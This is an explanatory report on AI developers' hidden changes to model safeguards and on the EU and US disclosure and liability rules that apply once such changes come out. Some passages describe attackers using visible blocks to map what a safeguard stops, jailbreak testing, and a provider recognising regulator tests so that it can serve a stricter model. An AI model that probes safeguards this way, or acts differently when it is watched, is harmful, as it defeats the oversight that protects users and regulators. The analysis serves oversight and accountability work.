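# Secret changes to AI safeguards: whether they stay secret, and what follows when they are exposed

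## What counts as a secret change to an AI system's safeguards

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program trained on text to answer requests, together with a set of safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits what the system will do or for whom, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or a clause in the customer's contract. The safeguards in force for one deployment of a model make up that deployment's safety configuration.

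Developers publish descriptions of their safeguards in usage policies and in system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The standard configuration is the one these documents describe for ordinary customers. Developers also run other configurations. For example, a defence ministry may get a model that refuses fewer requests, and an account that the developer suspects of copying the model may get a less capable version. Such a difference becomes a secret change when the developer keeps it, or its substance, from the people it affects or from those who oversee the company.

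The definition depends on how a system is publicly described, and public descriptions are imprecise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and is usually written up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Training also sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, so a model that departs from the Spec may simply be faulty. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI developers, found that the deployment standard behind some safeguards at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists high-level outcomes but no measurable protocols. Few changes would clearly breach a standard that vague. An outsider who notices odd behaviour therefore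 has to show both that the system differs from its description and that someone intended the difference.

### Where a configuration can change

Some technical safeguards are in the model itself, and others are in the system around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry report, also divides them this way. Contracts are a further kind of safeguard.

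Training is the deepest layer. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) so that it refuses more or less often or answers differently. This changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The staff who run the training and the tests know about the change, but customers of a hosted model see only its answers and cannot inspect the weights. The main exception is outside testers whom the developer lets in. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

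The system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. Changing it means editing text, which providers can do quickly, often as an ad hoc fix, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). *Position is Power* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's prompt outranks that of the deployer (a company that builds the model into its own product), and both can override the user, who often does not know these prompts exist. Consumer settings such as ready-made personas do not change this much. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) places them near the bottom of the hierarchy, with users still excluded from the foundational decisions.

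Inside the company, the product staff who maintain the prompt can read it. Most providers keep it confidential, and many models have instructions not to reveal it, but the text leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 prompts from 62 vendors, drawn from four community collections of leaked and reconstructed texts. Most of the wording was operating instructions, with little about values or refusals, and a matched comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves gave a similar result. An outsider may therefore learn little about safeguards from a leaked prompt, though a prompt can still contain an important one. Anthropic found that its June 2026 model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own app. A company that buys access to the same model and writes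 its own prompt does not get that fix.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that flag or block certain requests or answers. Routing sends a request to a different model from the one the user selected, and a classifier often triggers it. The engineers who run the service can change a classifier's threshold or a routing rule without retraining anything. Unless the developer labels the change, outsiders see only a block or a drop in quality. For Fable 5, the label depends on the product. In its apps, Anthropic passes a flagged request to a less capable model and tells the user which model answered. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the request fails by default and the response includes a reason and a category. That notice goes to the customer's software, whose developer decides whether to tell the user. In some other interfaces, the switch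 happens automatically and appears as an event in the session.

Monitoring covers what the developer does with the record of use. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or end that user's access. The Future of Life Institute lists account-level enforcement and safety identifiers among the safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5, along with refusal training and real-time classifiers. Safety identifiers are codes that let OpenAI tell apart the end users behind one customer's account. If a developer stopped monitoring one customer, the model's answers would look the same, but the staff who handle the logs would know, and the customer might too.

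A change in contract or usage terms may leave no technical trace. The lawyers and executives who negotiated the contract know its terms, and the customer holds a copy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions for certain governmental customers, and *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes a set of such exceptions for selected agencies. The same software may then do work for one customer that would breach another customer's terms, and testing the system's answers would not reveal this.

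### Who gains, who loses and who knows

A secret change can loosen a system's safeguards, tighten them, or redirect the system. Looser safeguards put third parties at risk, because the system will now help a customer with things it would refuse to do for others. That customer asked for the change and has little reason to complain. Stricter safeguards disadvantage the user, who would object if they found out. A redirected system still answers, but with a different model or toward a different end, and the user may mistake a weaker answer for the best one available. One change can do several of these things at once, as when a routing rule for virology questions both restricts what the user can get and redirects the request.

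Four audiences may or may not know of a change: regulators, affected users, the customer who ordered it, and the public. Regulators need to compare the configuration with the law and with the developer's own commitments. Affected users are the people whose requests pass through the configuration, and they are often not the customer. For example, an analyst at a ministry may use a system whose terms a procurement office agreed. The customer who ordered the change knows that it exists, though perhaps not how the developer carried it out. If the developer acts on its own initiative, for instance against a suspected competitor, no customer ordered the change, so one fewer outsider knows about it. The public includes journalists and independent researchers who might look for such changes.

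A developer can be open with one audience but not with others. The customer had signed the terms for Claude Gov, a variant for classified US government networks, but the blogger thezvi had to piece them together, partly from private sources, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages or because of local laws, but only for products it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The commitment does not cover a government or business that buys access by another route.

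### Hidden, half-hidden and buried

A change is most secret when its very existence is hidden, because nobody outside thinks to ask about it. Successful cases are not publicly known, so none can be cited as an example.

Developers also openly acknowledge some changes while withholding their content, which is different from keeping the changes secret. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, states at the start that it applies to mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. That passage does not name those models or explain how they differ. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives a little more detail. It offers one example of what the company may allow a government body to do, which is to analyse foreign intelligence, and lists what the company weighs, including the agency's legal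 authorities and the degree of independent and democratic oversight, but it names no customer. A journalist, legislator or other outsider who reads either page at least knows what to ask about.

A developer can also disclose a change where few people will look. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its 319-page system card described one safeguard that would act without the affected user's knowledge. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage a day later, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company had apologized and decided to make the safeguard visible. A regulator who read the card could have known about the safeguard from the first day, but a researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer would have seen no sign of it on the screen. The safeguard was effectively secret from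 that researcher, so deciding whether a change is secret requires first asking whom it is hidden from.

### Legitimate variants, legitimate silence

Non-standard configurations have ordinary uses. An intelligence analyst cleared to read classified files needs a model that will work on them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it explained that the same cybersecurity or biology query can be beneficial from a professional and dangerous from an attacker, so the developer has reason to consider who is asking as well as what they ask. The company runs verification programmes through which security and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

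Safety testing also needs variants. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against harmful answers, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic used such a version of its June 2026 model for red teaming, in which experts tried to draw out harmful abilities related to chemical and biological weapons. Few people would want the company to release that version to the public just so that everyone had the same model.

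Companies also have reasons to keep some details confidential. Prompts, classifiers and training methods cost money to develop, and a competitor could copy them. In government work, the customer may control what can be disclosed. For example, thezvi presumes that Anthropic could not prudently share its contract language without the department's permission.

The other argument is that attackers learn from what they can see. In an internal test, Anthropic let an automated attacker work on a short hacking task for 400 turns, restarting or rewinding whenever the safeguards blocked it. An attacker can use each visible block to work out what the safeguards stop, which is harder to do when a safeguard gives no sign that it has acted.

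This argument supports hiding how a safeguard works much more than it supports hiding that the safeguard exists. Anthropic chose to tell users each time a classifier diverts a cybersecurity request, even though cybersecurity is among the fields where it most fears misuse. An external bug bounty still produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a system's safeguards across the board) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief session. These results suggest that a developer can tell users when a safeguard has acted and still keep confidential how it decides.

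### One model, openly offered in two configurations

Two configurations can differ widely without their existence being secret, as the pair that Anthropic announced on June 9, 2026 shows. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and, in collaboration with the US government, provided Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. The two cost the same. They also have the same weights, as Anthropic stated in the system card and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same day.

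Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in having a set of classifiers outside the model's weights. When one of these detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. With the classifiers set to block, and nobody trying to get round them, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, while the company described the same model without those safeguards as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity.

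The announcement covered the topics, the reasons, which kind of customer would get the looser version, and what notice users of the stricter one would receive. It also revealed plans for a third configuration, in a programme for biologists, that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Even so, the public account is inconsistent. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" in certain domains and in another as having none. Anthropic's own tests fit the first description, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A reader checking whether a customer's version matched the published one would first have to decide which description to use.

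A developer can therefore openly announce even a large difference between the safeguards for national-security customers and those for other customers. A developer that stays silent is betting on how likely the change is to come out and how soon, and on how the harm from exposure will compare with what concealment gained in the meantime. The likelihood and timing of discovery depend on which layer the change sits in, how many people know about it and what means outsiders have of testing for it. The harm from exposure can include penalties, lawsuits, lost contracts and lost trust.

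## What developers must disclose and what they may withhold

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced AI require developers to announce every change to their safeguards. A developer's duties depend on how much the change affects the model's risks, who the customer is, and what the company has already told the public. Separate rules on trade secrets and classified information limit what regulators and outsiders can learn.

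All of these rules can be applied to one example. A large American developer sells a model to the public in many countries. It agrees to lower the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines) for a US defence agency, which runs its version on a classified network. The public model stays the same, and the developer's website does not mention the agency's version. Regulators, other customers and the public do not know that the two versions differ.

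### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's wording as of July 2026, requires the developer of such a model (the "provider" in the Act) to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, though it can still protect its trade secrets. The only document that Article 53 requires the developer to publish is a summary of the training content.

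Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A deliberate change in a refusal rate is not in itself a serious incident, so the developer in the example would not have to report it under that duty unless it led to harm.

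The developer would probably still have to document the change. Under Annex XI of the Act, providers of systemic-risk models must describe how they adapted the model, including by fine-tuning. If the developer retrained the model for the agency, that work belongs in the technical documentation, but nobody outside the company would see the entry until an authority asked for it. It is less clear whether a change made only in the contract must be documented, because the annex covers the model's acceptable-use policies but does not mention exceptions for single customers.

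Other business customers could not demand to know about the agency's version, since they do not use it. They would have a better claim if the developer had secretly made their own version stricter, because their documentation would then mislead them about the model's limitations, which Article 53 is meant to prevent.

### When a model report must change

The Act's duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't follow it must show compliance in some other adequate way.

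The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes much closer to the example than the Act does. Its signatories give the AI Office a model report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report must include the system prompt, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and a description of the versions on the market or in use, including how their systemic-risk mitigations differ. In the code's glossary, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including versions of the most advanced models that have few or no mitigations.

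On that wording, a signatory should report the agency's version if its lower refusal rate affects a systemic risk. For example, a version that answers more questions about biological weapons has different systemic-risk mitigations from the public model. The developer could reasonably leave out a version that only stops refusing to summarise violent intelligence reports, because that change may not affect those mitigations.

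The timing is less certain. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer materially holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities through further training, or in how people use it. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately and puts the changed model on the market, it must finish the risk assessment and the update before release. The AI Office then gets access within five business days of the signatory approving the update internally. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

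The developer initially decides whether a change is material. In the example, it might reason that vetted analysts on a closed network are less likely than the public to misuse the model, so the original justification still holds and no immediate update is needed. But signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. None of these exceptions clearly fits a model that has become more willing to help with dangerous requests. A signatory acting in good faith might therefore wait several months to report the agency's version, but it would struggle to justify leaving that version out indefinitely.

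Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the report unless national-security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American company cannot give classified information to officials in Brussels, so the AI Office might receive a report without the section on the agency's version.

The public would learn even less, because signatories publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe mitigations at a high level, which a developer could do without mentioning any individual customer. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also commits signatories to keep their model documentation up to date, but it implements duties to authorities and to companies that build on the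 model, and it does not create a public register of versions.

### The exclusion for military and national-security uses

The developer could also argue that the AI Act does not apply to the agency's version at all. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Both private contractors and ministries can rely on this exclusion.

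The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Recital 24, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, covers products with several uses. A provider that markets a system for both defence and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the armed forces' own use remains outside it. An army's use of a civilian system for defence is also outside the Act. If a military system is used for civilian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and whoever uses it that way must make sure the system complies.

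The exclusion also refers only to AI systems. An AI system is a product someone can use, such as a chatbot, while a general-purpose model is a component of it, and Articles 53 and 55 regulate the model. The drafters could have named both, as they did in Article 2(6), which exempts "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research. A regulator could therefore argue that even if the agency's system is exempt, the developer still has duties for the model, which it also sells to the public. The developer could answer that a variant made for one defence customer is effectively part of that customer's system. The regulator's reading fits the text better, but the text does not settle the question.

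The developer could also argue that the agency's version falls outside the Act because it may never leave American servers, and the Act covers providers that place a model on the market in the EU. But the public version is on the EU market, and the code of practice covers versions in use as well as versions on the market. Whether a signatory must report a version used only abroad depends on how much weight the AI Office gives to the code's reference to versions in use.

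If a European police force had asked for the lower refusal rate, the exclusion would not apply, because recital 24 of the Act treats law enforcement as a civilian purpose. It would be harder to say whether the exclusion applied to an interior ministry that ran both a police force and an intelligence service. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal commentary, expects national security to be hard to separate from public security in practice, and notes that a future ruling could bring the exclusion back into line with earlier EU case law.

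### What the Commission can demand and what it must keep confidential

If the AI Office suspected that the developer was running an undisclosed version, the European Commission could use *Article 91* of the EU AI Act to request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the office cannot judge whether providers meet their obligations. The Commission has been able to impose fines on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

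When documents are not enough, the European Commission can examine the model itself. Its *Article 92* provides for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and lets the AI Office question a provider about its internal safeguards beforehand. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may also ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests, which gives the provider less opportunity to recognise them and serve the Commission a stricter version of the model.

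Even this access works only if officials ask about the right version. Someone testing the public model in the example would find exactly what the public documents describe. It would be more effective to ask about every version in use and what each refuses to do. The developer might cite Article 2(3) or American secrecy law and refuse to answer for the agency's version, but the Commission would at least know that there was something to dispute. If the developer answered that no other version existed, it would be giving false information, which no claim of confidentiality would excuse. The consequences could go beyond a fine. Where an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request further mitigations and, where necessary, ask the provider to withdraw the model.

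Article 78 governs what officials may do with the answers. The European Commission's *Recital 167* summarises this as a duty on everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, national-security interests and classified information that they obtain in their work. Officials could therefore learn about the agency's version but not be free to tell journalists or other customers.

A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators face a "strictly necessary" standard while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. The criticism has some force, since the Act tells authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, and a company could dispute a broad request on that ground. But the implementing regulation of July 2026 addresses part of it. In formal proceedings, the Commission can make a company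 justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so. It may also disclose confidential information when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object. These rules apply once the Commission has opened a case, so they would not help an outsider find out whether there was anything to investigate.

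### California's transparency report

California requires more public disclosure than the EU does, but about a narrower set of risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk.

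A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, so a sale to a single agency counts. SB 53 does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to need a report. In the example, a developer whose framework counts any retraining of the model's refusals would have to publish a report. A developer whose threshold is based on capabilities could conclude that the same change did not count, since a model that refuses less often has not necessarily become more capable.

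Even a new report might not reveal the change. The developer has to list the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, which would not include an exception for one customer. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. If the developer had assessed the agency's version separately, that summary might mention it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what developers must disclose. It covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A secret change that made a model more willing to profile political activists would fall outside this definition, as would a secret reduction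 in quality for suspected competitors. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill lists this exclusion among the amendments. If a defence agency used the new version lawfully, the developer would therefore have a good argument that it creates no catastrophic risk under the law.

### False statements, redactions and federal contracts

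SB 53's ban on false statements may constrain the developer more than the reporting duty does. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

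The exact wording of the developer's public documents then matters. Suppose the company states in its framework that a classifier blocks requests about biological weapons in every deployment. If it removed that classifier for the agency and left the sentence in place, the sentence would be false, and executives who had approved the agency's contract could hardly claim good faith. If the company had promised the classifier only for general-access models, the statement would still be true after the same change. Such wording can protect a company legally, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar limit.

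SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell that something is missing. But the developer does not have to mark the omission of information it was never required to include, so if the agency's exception is not a generally applicable restriction, the developer can leave it out without readers seeing a gap. SB 53 also sets up no procedure for inspecting the unredacted text, so the state's attorney general would probably have to obtain it in an investigation.

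SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If the defence agency's contract forbade the developer to disclose the altered refusals, the contract would override any requirement in SB 53 to disclose them. If the contract merely allowed the agency to use a model with looser safeguards, the developer could comply with both and would still have to make any disclosure the law required. It is less clear whether the exception covers a sale through a cloud provider or defence contractor, because it refers only to contracts with a federal entity and the developer's contract would be with another company.

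### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline would make little difference in the example, because a deliberate change for one customer is not an incident unless something goes wrong.

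Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor could find an exception that the developer had no duty to publish by comparing its published framework with its contracts and its list of deployed versions. But if the audit excludes government deployments, or the auditor lacks the necessary clearance, the auditor could confirm that the public model matches its description and still miss a government agency's version.

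Federal officials have also tried to limit such state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still comply with these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

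### Trade secrets and classified information

Even where no law requires disclosure, the developer needs a legal basis to stop others from revealing the change. It can usually rely on trade-secret law to protect its own technical methods. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The training data that made the model refuse fewer of the agency's requests could qualify. The fact that the developer treats one customer differently is less likely to qualify, because keeping it secret may mostly help the company avoid criticism.

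Trade-secret law lets an owner sue people who take or leak a secret. It does not by itself excuse the owner from a duty to report to a regulator, or stop outsiders from working out the secret by lawful means. The 2016 law expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. Finding a hidden safeguard by sending test questions to a public model is therefore not in itself trade-secret theft, though the developer's terms of use may forbid the testing.

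Classification is a stronger form of secrecy, and only the government can impose it. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, an authorised official may classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. The information must belong to a listed category, such as military operations or intelligence activities, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. In the example, the developer produced the changed settings for the agency, so the agency could classify them if an adversary could learn from them how the agency uses the model.

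The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. The agency could not properly classify the change just because it contradicted the developer's public promises. Outsiders will find this ban hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose, and an official with a genuine security reason can classify information that is also embarrassing. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they believe is improper, but in the example they would mostly be the agency's own staff and the developer's cleared employees.

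An official who classifies information normally sets a date or event, up to 25 years ahead, when the classification will end. The order also automatically declassifies historically valuable records at 25 years, with exceptions. AI changes every few months, so a secret kept that long would have lost nearly all practical importance by the time it came out.

### What a records request could obtain

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. A journalist could ask the defence agency for its contract with the developer. FOIA covers only records that agencies hold, so the request could not uncover a change that the developer made on its own initiative for private customers.

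Three of FOIA's exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which might include the description of what the altered model will do. A court can review whether the agency classified it properly, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. If admitting that the contract existed would reveal classified information, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny having any such record.

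Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The developer's account of how it changed the model would probably qualify. The agency's own promises in the contract are less likely to qualify, because the agency did not obtain them from the developer.

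Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that an opponent could not normally obtain in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision. It could cover a memo in which agency staff debated whether to ask for fewer refusals. It would not normally cover the signed contract, which records a decision already made. Letters between the agency and the developer are also difficult to withhold under the exemption, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that it did not cover communications from outsiders pursuing their own interests.

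An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The journalist might therefore get the contract's date, value and general purpose, with the description of the safeguards blacked out. That would confirm that a special arrangement existed without revealing its content. A FOIA suit over the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies raises the same issues.

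### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

The developer's employees know about the change, and most will have signed confidentiality agreements. These agreements can stop an employee from giving technical details to a competitor or, in many cases, a journalist, but they are much less effective at preventing reports to the authorities.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting concerns, or to punish them for reporting. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel,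 send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator who tested the agency's version would qualify, but an engineer who adjusted its system prompt or a lawyer who drafted the contract might not. Those employees could rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects workers in general when they report suspected violations of law to the government. That section is less useful for reporting a change that seems dangerous but breaks no law.

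Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. In the example, if the developer had told investors that all its customers got the same safeguards, an employee who knew this was false could tell the SEC despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. If the company had not misled investors, the rule would probably not help.

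The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The code of practice also lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture. This covers anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it.

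None of this allows an employee to give classified information to someone without clearance. In the example, a cleared engineer could not send the agency's settings to California's attorney general or the AI Office. The engineer could report to the defence department's inspector general, and section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code protects employees of defence contractors who report a violation of law related to a contract. The inspector general could then investigate whether the agency or the contractor had broken the law, but would have no particular reason to check whether the developer had kept its promises to the public.

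## Legal liability after a hidden change becomes known

After a hidden change is exposed, the developer is liable only if someone can show that the developer broke a legal duty. Under most of the available laws, that means finding a statement that the hidden configuration made false. A lawyer would look first in the developer's own safety documents.

### How a published safety policy raises the risk

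If the developer promised in its framework to run a biological-weapons classifier in every deployment and then removed it, a claimant could prove the broken promise with the framework and evidence of the removal. If the developer had published nothing, the claimant would have to argue that it had a duty to speak, which is usually harder. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main securities-fraud rule over a "pure omission", meaning silence that does not make any statement misleading, though they can still sue over a half-truth.

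A developer worried only about lawsuits would therefore publish as little as it could. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish a framework, but they can still write it vaguely. Courts often dismiss claims over statements too general or aspirational for anyone to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's code of ethics and then resigned after breaking it. The court reasoned that the code described how staff ought to behave and did not promise that they all would.

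A lawsuit based on Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) would probably fail for similar reasons. The pledge that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made when the company's shares began trading in November 2026 is a harder case. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Yet thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow down without the rest of the industry. An investor's lawyer could cite both the pledge and the prospectus, but would still need evidence, such as internal emails, that Anthropic had released a model without the confidence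 Amodei described.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that told investors it believed its safeguards were adequate, without disclosing contradictory test results it held, could face liability.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

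The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom is a close precedent for cases where a safeguard differs from its description. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the provider from accessing the content of a call. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept encryption keys that could let it do so. Zoom settled without paying a fine and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments.

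A developer that secretly gave paying customers a weaker model would be in a similar position, because those customers would not be getting the product it had described. The defence agency's version is a harder case for the FTC. Ordinary customers still get the public model as described, so the FTC would have to show that many of them cared what the developer sold to someone else.

The FTC can also act when a company said nothing, by treating the silence as an unfair practice. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and that this injury is neither reasonably avoidable by consumers nor outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *International Harvester* (1984), the agency used this test against a manufacturer that had not properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors.

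The penalties for a first offence are modest. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines of just over $53,000 per violation (the 2025 rate) if the company breaks the order. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency can no longer use its quickest court procedure to get consumers' money back. It must use a slower one and show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

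### Securities fraud

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material;
- it did so knowingly or, in most courts, with extreme recklessness;
- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling; and
- the falsehood caused the investor's loss.

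For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that investors relied on a company's public statements, on the theory that the market price reflects them. To show a loss, investors typically point to a fall in the price when the truth came out. If the price barely moves, they can recover little. The SEC can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss, and can seek fines, repayment of profits and orders barring executives from running public companies.

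Materiality would be the hard part in the example. A reasonable investor might not care about one agency's refusal rate if the contract brought in a tiny share of revenue, but would probably care if the change put a much larger business at risk, for instance by exposing the developer to a European fine.

Companies that sell shares to the public also face a stricter rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic filed such a statement in October 2026. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the statement's warning that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Courts have sometimes found that a company misleads investors when it describes a risk as hypothetical although the harm has already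 happened. A prospectus could be misleading in this way if it warned that safeguards might fail when the company had already secretly switched one off.

### Claims by customers

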